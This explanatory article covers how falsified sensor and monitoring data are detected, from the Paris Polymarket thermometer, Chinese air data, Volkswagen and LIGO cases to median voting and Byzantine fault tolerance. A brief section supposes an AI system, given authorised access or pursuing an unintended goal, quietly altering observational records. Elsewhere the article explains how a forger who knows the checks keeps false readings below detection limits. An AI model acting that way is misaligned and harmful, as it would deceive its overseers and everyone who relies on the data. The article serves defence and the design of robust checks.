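# Keeping shared measurement infrastructure trustworthy against AI-driven data falsification

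## What is shared measurement infrastructure, and what counts as falsifying it?

Shared measurement infrastructure is the set of instruments, data links, processing systems and archives whose data many parties rely on but few can check alone. It includes national weather stations, weather satellites, urban air-quality monitors, river gauges, and the seismometers that register earthquakes and underground explosions. An insurer that pays out on a rainfall total and a government that reports on a warming climate both use measurements from someone else's equipment. Neither can repeat those measurements, because the conditions have since changed.

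People trust these networks partly because they trust those who run them and partly because the measurements are redundant. Several instruments observe the same thing, or related things, so a wrong reading is usually inconsistent with the others. Routine checks use these inconsistencies mainly to find breakdowns and mistakes. It is a separate question whether redundancy also protects against someone who knows the checks and deliberately alters readings at many stations at once.

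Falsification here means deliberately altering the observational record, whether by tampering with the instrument's surroundings, the archive, or anything in between. It includes inventing readings and selectively deleting real ones. It excludes honest mistakes and open refusals to publish, since users can see the gap. Some cases are borderline. If an official puts a dirty city's only air monitor in its cleanest park, the readings are true of the park but become false when someone files them as readings of the city.

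### From the air to the archive

When an automatic weather station reports 31.4 °C on a summer afternoon, several people and machines handle that number before anyone uses it.

A temperature measurement starts with the air around the sensor. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes the standard guide to weather instruments. Its opening chapter, *General*, uses air temperature to show how errors build up. The thermometer sits in a shelter that should hold air at the same temperature as the air outside, on a site that should represent the surrounding region. Temperatures in effective and ineffective shelters can differ by 3 °C or more, and nearby buildings can add large errors. A forger can exploit these effects by warming the air at the sensor, so that every later stage correctly processes a misleading number. French police had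 to consider this possibility after an odd temperature spike at a Paris airport, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

A forger could also tamper with the instrument itself. *Near-Surface Air Temperature Measurements* (Aranda, Bottacin and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern electrical thermometer, in which a current runs through a platinum wire whose resistance depends on temperature. Electronics digitise the resistance, convert it to degrees and store the result in a data logger. The conversion uses a calibration curve, which the team, at Italy's national metrology institute, obtained by comparing each thermometer with reference standards at eight temperatures between −15 and 40 °C. The forger could interfere with the electrical signal, replace the logger's internal software or alter a coefficient in the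 curve. Encryption protects a number only after the sensor has produced it. *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications*, Bhattacharjee and Das's survey of ways to falsify sensor data, points out that cryptography cannot detect a sensor that delivers false data.

Calibration also links distant stations. WMO's guide describes an unbroken chain of comparisons from the field thermometer through working standards to a national or international reference. A laboratory that shifted its working standard by 0.2 °C would shift every thermometer it then calibrated. Such a laboratory is a common point of control, meaning a supplier, operator, code base or signal through which one party could alter many instruments at once.

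WMO's *Measurements at Automatic Weather Stations* treats the station, the modem that transmits its readings and the central computer that receives them as parts of one system. If the link runs only one way, WMO advises operators to add control codes to each message so that the receiver can check its integrity. A simple code catches interference on the line, but the sender needs a secret key to stop a forger who can change the message and recompute the code. If the link runs both ways, whoever controls the central computer can also send commands that change a station's configuration.

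At the centre, software gathers the readings, applies quality control (routine checks that flag implausible or inconsistent observations) and computes products such as daily means. Many data networks also have intermediate collection points, where an attacker can alter readings without going near the instruments. Bhattacharjee and Das note that an attacker who takes over one of these points can manipulate the data of many devices at once.

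The 31.4 °C reading finally enters the archive, where it joins decades of earlier values. Climate researchers depend on the station's documented history as much as on its numbers, because a new instrument or site can shift the readings in a way that looks like a change in the climate. For that reason, WMO asks operators to run old and new instruments side by side for at least a year. A forger with access to the archive could rewrite past temperatures or, more subtly, edit the station's history. For example, the forger could add a change of instrument that never happened, so that researchers later correct for it and introduce an error into the temperature record.

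### Errors, frauds and forgers

Four kinds of trouble can produce a wrong value at any of these stages, and they differ in what they demand of a checker.

Error is the ordinary way for a reading to be wrong. In metrology it means the measured value minus a reference value, and it can occur without anyone intending it, as when a fan fails, a spider builds a web in the shelter, or a technician types 13 for 31. In independent fraud, people falsify readings separately, each for their own reasons, like an observer who makes up a value to avoid a walk in the rain. In coordinated fraud, one party, or several by agreement, falsifies many readings for the same purpose. A check-aware forger knows the checks applied to the data and shapes the false readings to pass them. Bhattacharjee and Das make a similar distinction when they sort attackers by prior knowledge (none, partial or complete), which includes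 knowledge of how the honest data usually vary and of current detection methods.

Coordinating across stations and knowing how the data are checked are separate advantages for a forger. Someone who knows the checks may control only one station, and a group that controls twenty may know little about the checks. Forgers with both advantages are the hardest to defend against.

Computer scientists have drawn a related distinction between malicious and non-malicious faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote that researchers working on dependable systems had come to see non-malicious faults as only part of the problem. Their list of intruders includes vandals, corrupt insiders, agents of hostile governments and malicious software.

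Checks designed to catch errors usually rely on two facts. Faults at different stations are mostly unrelated, so the neighbours of a broken thermometer are probably sound. Faults also do not adapt to the checks, so a drifting sensor will not stop drifting just short of the limit at which the software raises a flag. The first fact does not hold for coordinated fraud, which can falsify neighbouring stations together, and the second does not hold for a forger who knows the checks and can keep false readings within the limit.

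### Thirty thermometers

Imagine a region with 30 thermometers, each of which reports one average temperature a day. Every reading is the sum of three parts:

reading = regional weather + station offset + noise

The regional weather is the same for all 30 stations on a given day. The station offset is a fixed difference known from years of records. For example, a hilltop station may run 2 °C cooler than the plain. Noise is whatever remains, from causes such as a passing cloud, a pocket of still air or imperfect electronics, and it varies from day to day around zero.

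The standard deviation, which measures how widely the noise varies, is 0.5 °C in this example. With the usual bell-shaped distribution, the noise is within 0.5 °C of zero on about two days in three and within 1 °C on about 95 days in 100. The example also assumes that the noise at each station is independent of the noise at other stations and on other days.

The 0.5 °C is an assumed round number. Aranda and colleagues compared each of six identical thermometers on one site with the mean of the six, and put the uncertainty of the differences at 0.03 to 0.12 °C. They also cite an international climate requirement of 0.5 °C for the total uncertainty of an air-temperature measurement. Stations scattered over a region differ by local weather as well as by instrument, so a figure well above 0.03 to 0.12 °C seems reasonable. Independence is a more generous assumption, because real stations often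 share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and code.

Averaging reduces independent noise, so the mean of all 30 readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.09 °C. It does not reduce bias, an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If all 30 thermometers read 0.3 °C too high, their mean is also 0.3 °C too high, and adding 300 more with the same fault would not change that.

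To check one station, an analyst subtracts the known offsets from the readings, estimates the regional weather as the mean of the other 29 stations, and subtracts that estimate from the station's reading. The result is a residual, which is a reading minus the value expected from other readings or from a physical model. For a station whose data haven't been falsified, the residual scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.51 °C. This is slightly more than the noise alone because the estimate from the other 29 stations is also a little uncertain.

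The analyst must then choose a limit, commonly three standard deviations, which here is about 1.53 °C. The residual of a genuine reading exceeds that limit by chance 0.27% of the time. This is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine readings that a check wrongly flags. At that rate, 30 stations producing 10,950 readings a year would raise about 30 false alarms. A tighter limit would catch more fraud but waste more of the inspectors' time.

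Detection power is the chance that the check flags a false reading, and it depends on how far the reading has been shifted. If someone adds 2 °C to one thermometer for one day, the check has about an 82% chance of flagging it. The chance falls to 15% for 1 °C and 2% for 0.5 °C. But if the 0.5 °C shift lasts for 30 days and the analyst applies the same three-standard-deviation rule to the month's average residual, the power rises to about 99%, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shift.

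The case above has one false station among honest neighbours. If ten people acting independently each falsify one station by 1 °C, some up and some down, their effects on the regional mean largely cancel, and each false station still has roughly a 15% chance per day of being flagged. If one party moves all ten up by 1 °C, the false readings also raise the comparison value, and each false station's chance of being flagged falls to about 5%. The honest stations now look too cold, so the check flags them nearly four times as often as it should, and the regional mean is a third of a degree too high. If the party moves all 30 stations by the same amount, the residuals do not change, because the method cannot distinguish a shift common to every station from the weather.

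WMO's guide calls comparing a station with its neighbours effective where the region has enough reliable stations. It assumes that, if those stations are adequate, the errors in the neighbours' estimate average to zero over time. That assumption is sensible for ordinary error, but a forger who coordinates false readings across stations sets out to make it false.

Knowing the limit helps even a forger who controls only one station. A forger who doesn't know it and adds 1.4 °C to every reading will be flagged on about 40% of days, when the day's noise pushes the total over the 1.53 °C limit. A forger who knows the limit and can see the other stations' readings first can report exactly 1.4 °C above their mean. The average falsification is the same size, but the daily check never flags it. A test of the monthly average would expose this forger, and one who also knew about that test would have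 to keep the average shift under about 0.28 °C. The checks therefore still limit how much an informed forger can falsify the data, but they lose most of their value for detecting the forger.

### Noticing, identifying and recovering

A defender may want to notice that something is wrong, identify which readings are false, or recover the true value despite them. These goals require different amounts of redundancy.

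If two thermometers on the same mast read 31 °C and 27 °C, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. A third thermometer that reads 27 °C shows that the 31 °C reading is false, provided that at most one of the three is false. If two forged thermometers agree, the same reasoning wrongly rejects the genuine one. Detecting a false reading therefore takes one comparison with a genuine reading that the forger doesn't control, but identifying which reading is false takes enough genuine readings that the false group can't be mistaken for the true one. The number needed depends on how many instruments might be false, usually written f, and on whether their false readings can be coordinated.

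Recovery also requires that the remaining genuine instruments still cover the quantity being measured. Suppose inspectors prove that ten of the 30 thermometers were false and discard them. The mean of the other 20 still gives the regional temperature with only a small loss of precision, as the standard deviation rises from 0.09 °C to 0.11 °C. But if a valley's only thermometer was false, the actual reading for that day cannot be recovered, and neighbouring thermometers can only supply an estimate with a standard deviation of about half a degree. The order of difficulty mostly holds, although a median can sometimes give a usable regional value before anyone knows which stations were false.

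### Where AI comes in

AI plays three roles in this problem, one of which is as a forger's tool. Shifting the readings of 30 weather stations together, with believable noise at each and without breaking any known limit, takes meteorological knowledge and a lot of tedious work. Few people have the knowledge and are willing to do the work, which has provided some protection. An AI system that could read the published quality-control rules and generate the false data would weaken that protection.

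An AI system may also have authorised access. If an operator lets it maintain the processing code, tune the quality control or correct the archive, it can change readings without breaking in. It might do so because someone instructed it to, because an intruder had taken control of it, or because it was pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. For anyone checking the data, this is more like a corrupt insider than an outside attacker, and a single system serving many networks could change readings in all of them.

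In the remaining role, the AI system is the one deceived. Forecasting models, trading programs and controllers for power grids or irrigation can act on observations, often faster than a person could look at the numbers. Someone who wants to steer such a system may find it easier to falsify its inputs than to tamper with the system itself. The forger then has to fool only the automatic checks if the system acts before anyone compares the data with actual conditions.

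## How have falsified measurements been caught so far?

Four well-documented inquiries have examined possible measurement falsification involving an airport thermometer, Chinese air-quality data, Volkswagen's diesel cars and a gravitational-wave observatory. In the observatory case, investigators concluded that there had been no forgery. In the others, discovery took anywhere from hours to more than six years and usually depended on someone having a measurement that the forger had not tampered with.

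### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, including the day's highest temperature in a given city. In early April 2026, it settled its Paris temperature bets using a single Météo-France sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, according to Mealha in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (2026). Météo-France is the national weather service. Mealha notes that Polymarket has no way of its own to check the temperature if its primary source is corrupted.

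The sensor's reading jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) has the most detail on the second jump. The temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. Each jump produced the station's highest temperature of the day, the figure that decided the bets.

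On 6 April, one trader won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet, using an account less than a month old, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. (DL News gives the winning temperature as 21 °C, while Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, give 22 °C.) Michigan Public reported that on 15 April a trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. That payout implies a probability of about half a percent. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet. Still, long shots sometimes win, and the winnings alone would not show that anyone had tampered with the thermometer.

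The weather data are better evidence. Both spikes would have passed a simple check for impossible values, because *Fiche climatologique*, Météo-France's summary of the station's climate, lists an April record of 28.6 °C. But no other station in the area recorded the second spike, according to a Bubblemaps analysis cited by Michigan Public. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, told DL News that one station showed a sharp jump in the early evening that did not appear in any neighbouring observation. The fall in humidity also fits a local source of heat, since warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity.

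Comparing stations works here only if the analyst compares the right quantity. Suppose the false reading on 15 April ran 5 °C too high for half an hour. That would raise the day's average by only about 0.1 °C, and the daily check on the 30 thermometers in the earlier example would flag a shift that small about 0.3% of the time, hardly more often than it flags a genuine reading. The day's maximum, though, rose by 3.1 °C, and a few minutes of false data are enough to raise a maximum.

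People outside Météo-France noticed first. According to Kennedy and colleagues, members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike, apparently the same evening, and later the second. Traders also raised doubts on a weather forum. Hallali, who once worked for Météo-France, reported the anomaly because his firm certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay out when a measurement crosses a set value. Météo-France's technicians then examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. In its statement to DL News, the agency cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" but did not say what they were.

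Noticing the first spike did not prevent the second, nine days later. Polymarket switched to a station at Paris-Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets, according to Mealha. The switch did not add a comparison between stations.

The method used in the alleged tampering remains unproven. Forum users suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, and Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor's housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees. A digital signature on the data would not have prevented that. No arrest or official explanation seems to have followed. In May, *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, by historian Jamie Pietruska in the Philadelphia Inquirer, still described the tampering as alleged. In July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet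 providers to block Polymarket, but its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives illegal gambling as the reason.

### Blue-sky days in China

The Paris spikes were large and brief. In China, local officials had a reason to make small changes to readings for years. The government began publishing a daily air pollution index for major cities in 2000 and called a day with an index of 100 or less a "blue sky" day. From 2003, a city needed blue sky days at least 80% of the time to qualify for a national environmental award. An official whose city recorded 102 had a strong reason to report 99, and much less reason to report 160 as 150.

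That incentive leaves a pattern in the data. Pollution varies smoothly, so days just above the threshold should be about as common as days just below it. Suppose a city has 100 days a year with an index between 96 and 105. In an unaltered record, roughly half would fall on each side of the threshold, and chance would rarely make the split more uneven than 60 to 40. If officials record half of the days above the threshold as just below it, the split becomes 75 to 25, which is five standard deviations from even.

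Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for this kind of gap in the particulate pollution that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010. About half of the cities had a suspicious gap at the threshold. The suspicious reports also tended to fall on days when they would be hardest to detect, which suggests that some officials considered how the numbers would look to others. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, had found a similar gap in 37 large cities that grew after the award rule took effect in 2003. The official index still rose and fell with visibility and with satellite measurements of haze, so the manipulation seemed to affect the count of blue-sky days more than the general pattern of pollution.

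Both tests for a gap used only the falsified record and knowledge of what the officials wanted, without a second instrument. This makes the method cheap but easy to evade. If officials had lowered every value by a tenth, they would have gained blue-sky days without leaving a break at 100. A gap can also raise suspicion without showing which days are false or what the true values were.

*Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2016) made a more independent comparison, checking Beijing's official data against readings from the United States embassy's own air monitor. The official data had too few days just above the threshold and too many just below it, but the embassy's did not. The leading digits in the official data also departed from the usual pattern for air-pollution measurements until a change in measurement at the end of 2012. The embassy's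 data fitted that pattern equally well throughout, so a change in the pollution itself is unlikely to explain why the official data's fit improved.

The national government then automated its monitoring, with cities switching over on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch, and found that particulate concentrations rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic monitors were right, a true concentration of 100 had previously been reported as about 74. That is far more than officials could achieve by moving a few borderline days across a threshold, so the tests for a gap had probably missed most of the bias. Some of the rise may have come from new equipment or new sites instead of the end of deliberate falsification. Whatever the cause, people searched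 online more often for face masks and air filters after automation.

Once automation made the reports harder to alter, some officials interfered with the air entering the instruments instead. In Xi'an in February and March 2016, staff from the local environmental authority repeatedly entered one of the city's national monitoring stations and blocked its sampler with cotton yarn. The station sent its readings directly to the national monitoring centre, which noticed during a routine review on 5 March that they were unusually low. The tampering had lasted about a month. A court later sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for damaging a computer information system, although they had physically blocked the sampler. The French complaint about the Paris thermometer rests on a similar legal idea.

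The tampering in Linfen, in Shanxi province, went on for longer than in Xi'an. Between April 2017 and March 2018, people working for the head of the city's environmental bureau interfered with six national stations about 100 times, by blocking the samplers or spraying water on the equipment. The environment ministry eventually noticed abnormal data, and a court convicted 16 people in May 2018. The Linfen group may have gone undetected for longer because it tampered with six stations, while the Xi'an group was caught at one, and false readings are harder to spot when nearby stations' readings are also false. But two cases can't establish this, and the groups may simply have differed in luck or care.

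In both prosecutions, the national authorities were independent of the local officials and wanted to know what those officials were hiding. If the national government itself had ordered the falsification, its authorities would not have been an independent check, and an outsider would have needed something like the embassy's monitor or a foreign satellite to detect it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

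Unlike most of the Chinese officials, Volkswagen's engineers knew precisely when the check would take place and what it would involve. To approve a car for sale in the United States, regulators measured its exhaust in a laboratory while it ran on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as speed, steering position and running time to recognise the test, then turned the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs.

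The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, and nobody altered their readings. Volkswagen instead changed what the instruments measured, as someone does by heating a thermometer. The readings were accurate for the car on rollers but did not describe the same car on the road. Volkswagen was an early check-aware forger, and an unusually successful one, because its software did not have to keep the falsification small. The software could allow very high emissions on the road as long as it limited them during the test.

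A different kind of measurement exposed the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. Testing more cars on rollers would not have helped, because the results would have agreed with each other and all been misleading.

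Two comparisons made these results hard to dismiss. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the team tested them on rollers at a California state laboratory, so their emission controls could work. A BMW that the team also drove on the road mostly stayed near or below the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the excess, and Volkswagen could less plausibly argue that the laboratory limit was unrealistic for any diesel car in traffic.

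Even so, a suspicious result did not prove cheating. European researchers had found high emissions from diesel cars on the road by 2011, but innocent factors such as hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can also cause a gap between road and laboratory results. After the American results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that made little difference. California's regulators kept testing. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The first of the cars dated from the 2009 model year, so the deception had lasted more than six years, including about 16 months after the road tests were published.

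The university's engineers, their instruments and their test conditions were all independent of the company. The test conditions mattered most, because if the engineers had taken their portable equipment into the laboratory and followed the official schedule, they would have confirmed the false result.

### Was LIGO's first signal planted?

Volkswagen cheated a check from outside, but physicists at LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, had to consider whether someone inside their own project had faked a signal. LIGO looks for gravitational waves, which are faint distortions of space produced by violent events such as black hole collisions. Its two American detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, are about 3,000 km apart. On 14 September 2015 both recorded a signal lasting about a fifth of a second, which changed the relative length of their four-kilometre arms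 by roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. If real, it was the first direct detection of a gravitational wave.

The physicists had a particular reason for doubt. In September 2010, a few of the project's leaders had secretly added an artificial signal to the data to test the collaboration. The analysts found it and estimated that chance noise would produce something as convincing only about once in 7,000 years. They had prepared a paper on the discovery by the time the leaders revealed in March 2011 that the signal was artificial. The exercise showed that the analysts could find a signal, but also that people with authorised access and a good understanding of the physics could produce a false one that passed the scientific checks.

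In 2015 the leaders confirmed that they had not run another test, so the collaboration investigated whether someone had run an unauthorised one. A forger would have needed to predict accurately the wave that two merging black holes produce, and to make the false signal appear at the two detectors a believable interval apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it takes at most about 10 milliseconds to pass from one site to the other. The delay in the 2015 signal was about 7 milliseconds.

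A forger would have had to do more than add the wave to the stored data. Feedback systems hold LIGO's mirrors in position, so a disturbance to the mirrors also appears, in altered form, in the signals that control them. Each detector records more than 200,000 other channels that monitor the equipment and its surroundings. A convincing forgery would have had to agree with all the relevant channels at both sites, and the forger would then have had to remove any trace of the equipment or code used. The investigators examined the channels through which staff normally add test signals, followed the September signal through the control systems, and found no sign of an artificial source.

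The LIGO team could not prove that forging its 2015 gravitational-wave signal was impossible. Part of the case against forgery was a judgement that no one person was likely to know every subsystem well enough, so several experts would have had to conspire and keep quiet. Harry Collins, a sociologist who had followed the search for decades, discusses the worry in *Gravity's Kiss* (2017). The argument that a forger would have needed accomplices seems reasonable for 2015, but it would be weaker today if an AI system could supply the expertise that a lone insider lacked.

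The inquiry and the other checks took about five months, and LIGO announced the discovery in February 2016. The investigators belonged to the collaboration they were investigating, so they had the necessary knowledge but not much independence. Stronger outside support came in August 2017, when LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded the collision of two neutron stars. A NASA satellite detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the gravitational waves, and telescopes around the world then found the fading remains. These observations, which no one at LIGO could have arranged, show that the detectors can register real events. They don't strictly prove that the 2015 signal was genuine, but they make an elaborate forgery a much less plausible explanation for it.

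### The cases that nobody found

These cases can't be used to calculate what share of falsifications get caught, because nobody knows how many took place. If investigators catch three forgers, there may have been four in total or four hundred.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The Paris spikes came to light partly because traders and an insurance specialist had money at stake and were watching one station closely. Most weather stations get no such scrutiny. A forger who raised the temperature by 1 °C over several hours and placed smaller bets might have gone unnoticed.

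The surviving record of older gambling cases also overrepresents failed and clumsy attempts at falsification. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the temperatures that newspapers printed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Others altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, and the Weather Bureau responded by asking editors to reject any report with erasures. Officials who refused bribes had more reason to report them than officials who accepted, and a careful forger could avoid erasures by writing out a clean copy.

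Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of falsified records, including those nobody found, by comparing two independent searches. If one inspector finds 20 falsified records, another finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 10, or 60. The calculation assumes that a record missed by the first inspector is no harder for the second to find. Skilful forgeries break that assumption, because a change small enough to escape one check will often escape another. The estimate would then be too low, possibly by a lot.

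A more dependable way to measure detection is to plant a known number of falsifications, as LIGO's leaders did in 2010, and count how many the checkers find. One trial is too few to estimate a rate well, but if checkers found all of 100 planted falsifications, their true miss rate would probably be below about 3%. That figure would apply only to forgeries like the ones planted, and a real forger may be more skilled than the people who designed the test.

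## How many instruments does it take to outvote false ones?

Engineers can calculate how much redundancy is enough if they assume a limit, f, on how many instruments are false. Past cases can't show this. Engineers usually also assume that a forger can see every other reading and coordinate the f false instruments to report anything. A rule that works under these conditions works against any forger who controls no more than f instruments.

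### Counting at one trusted centre

Suppose first that several thermometers measure the same air without noise and report to one office that everyone trusts, and that a forger can control up to f of them. The office needs at least f + 1 thermometers to notice a false reading, because at least one reading will then be correct and will differ from any false ones. With only f thermometers, the forger could control them all and make their false readings match.

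To recover the true temperature when up to f thermometers may be false, the office needs 2f + 1 thermometers. At least f + 1 of them then report the true value, so they outnumber the false ones even if those all agree on another value. Five thermometers can therefore tolerate two false ones. If three read 27 °C and two read 31 °C, the true temperature is 27 °C. With one honest thermometer fewer, the office would see two readings of each value and could not tell which pair was false.

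A forger's instruments are hard to outvote because they are not easily detected. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) worked out how a program that controls an industrial process can tolerate faulty sensors. If the program can detect every failed sensor, it can discard them and needs only one working sensor out of n. If failed sensors can report any value, the working sensors have to outnumber them.

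Marzullo also considered sensors that fail for a while and then recover. In that case f must cover every sensor that fails while the program is collecting its readings. A forger who alters ten of the 30 stations on Monday, another ten on Tuesday and the last ten on Wednesday has only ten false votes each day. But if an office averages each station's readings over the three days before comparing stations, all 30 averages are contaminated.

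Noise weakens both rules, and the f + 1 rule is enough only when the falsification is large compared with the noise. With the running example's noise of 0.5 °C, the difference between unfalsified readings from two thermometers has a standard deviation of about 0.71 °C. An office that raises an alarm at three standard deviations ignores any difference below 2.1 °C. If one thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the office will notice on only about 6% of days.

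Noise also rules out a simple majority vote, since honest readings no longer match exactly. The office can instead use the median, the middle reading when all are in order. If f of 2f + 1 readings are false, the median can't be higher than every honest reading, because all f + 1 honest readings would then lie below it, and only f readings can. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than every honest reading. The office can't recover the exact temperature, but the forger can't push the median outside the range of the honest readings. With 30 stations, this protection holds for up to 14 false ones.

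### What the median protects against

If ten of the 30 stations read far too high, the median is halfway between the 15th and 16th lowest readings. Both come from the 20 honest stations, but from the upper part of their noise, so the median is about 0.33 °C too high on average. Exaggerating the false readings further doesn't change the median. By contrast, a single false source can distort a plain average by any amount, as Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*.

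The median protects much less against small falsifications. The table shows the typical error when a forger raises the readings of ten of the 30 stations by the same amount and leaves their natural noise in place.

| Amount added at each of ten stations | Error in the mean | Error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.17 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 1 °C | 0.33 °C | 0.28 °C |
| 2 °C | 0.67 °C | 0.33 °C |
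| 10 °C | 3.33 °C | 0.33 °C |

Using the median instead of the mean gives little more protection against a forger who wants to warm the regional record by a sixth of a degree. Shifts this small matter in a climate record, and a comparison between neighbouring stations is least likely to flag them.

With 14 false stations, the median's typical error grows to about 0.76 °C. With 15, one of the two middle readings belongs to the forger, who can move the median by any amount. The median is also less precise than the mean when all 30 stations are honest. Its standard deviation is about 0.11 °C, against 0.09 °C for the mean, so an office that switches to the median loses as much precision as it would by removing about 11 stations.

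### Why no method gets past one half

A better calculation than the median might reduce the errors in the table, but it could not reliably find the true value if half the instruments were false. Kosut and Tong (2006), in *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, explain why by imagining sensors that all know a message and must pass it to a centre. If half the sensors are false, they can choose a different message and otherwise behave exactly as honest sensors would. The centre then has two equal groups that it cannot tell apart, and can only guess which is honest.

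Kosut and Tong found that false sensors do no lasting harm if they make up less than half of the total. The centre requests a piece of the message from one sensor, then requests a short fingerprint of that piece from randomly chosen others, and accepts the piece if more than half the fingerprints match. A false sensor must therefore send the correct piece or have it rejected. For a long message, these checks add almost nothing to the amount of data sent. This result is more favourable than the one for thermometers because every honest sensor has the exact message. Honest thermometers measure the temperature only to within their noise, so a forger who controls just a third of the stations can still move the answer.

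Many networks answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ground shook or whether a pollutant exceeded its limit. Marano, Matta and Tong showed in 2009 that once half of the sensors are false, their reports give the centre that collects them no new information about the answer. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) gives a short proof for sensors that each send a single yes or no.

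For example, suppose each sensor observes correctly 80% of the time, but the false sensors report the opposite of what they observe. When the event has happened, honest sensors report yes 80% of the time and false ones 20%. When it hasn't, the figures swap. If half the sensors are false, a randomly chosen report is a yes 50% of the time whether or not the event has happened.

The forger may need fewer sensors than that. In the same example, honest sensors are wrong 20% of the time, but false sensors that know the true answer can report the opposite every time. They can then cancel out the honest reports while making up only 37.5% of all sensors. That calculation assumes the reports are anonymous and cover a single round. An office that keeps each sensor's history could notice that the same group always disagrees with the rest, and discount it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information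 Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) studies defences that isolate suspicious sensors in this way, including simulations of 20 sensors with as many as nine false. Such a history can help while honest sensors are the majority, but it can't break a tie between two halves that have behaved equally well.

### When several centres must agree

The rules so far rely on one trusted office. But two countries that share a river may each want to calculate the rainfall for themselves, or the 30 stations may have to agree on a regional temperature without an office. A false participant can then report 27 °C to one party and 31 °C to another. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty component may report anything, including different values to different receivers, and may coordinate with other faulty components.

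The name comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story to attract attention to the problem, and that he changed the generals from Albanian to Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

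Three generals can't solve the problem if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants, Anna and Boris, to attack. Boris, the traitor, tells Anna that the commander ordered him to retreat. Anna must still attack, because the commander is loyal.

Now the commander is the traitor and orders Anna to attack and Boris to retreat. Boris is loyal this time and truthfully tells Anna that he was ordered to retreat. Anna has received the same two messages as before, so she must attack again. By the same reasoning, Boris must obey his order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things, and no other rule would help, because it would make one of them disobey a loyal commander in some other case. Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal arguments like this one, which often mislead in this field, and cite a rigorous proof of the same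 result.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let 30 stations agree despite ten false ones. Three generals could then each simulate ten stations and use the method to agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. More than two thirds of the stations must therefore be honest. Agreement despite f false stations takes at least 3f + 1 stations in total, so 30 stations can tolerate at most nine false ones.

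Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then takes the majority of the three values received. If the commander is loyal and sends 27, each loyal lieutenant gets at least two correct values and at most one wrong one from a traitorous lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor and sends 25, 27 and 31 to three loyal lieutenants, they all have the same three values after the exchange. There is no majority, but any fixed rule, such as taking the median, gives them all the same answer.

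With more traitors, the generals must also pass on what they heard about what others heard, and so on, with one round of relaying for each traitor. This quickly becomes impractical. With 30 stations and nine traitors, the original method would need about 76.5 trillion messages to settle one station's reading. Later methods need far fewer messages, but without signatures they still need as many participants.

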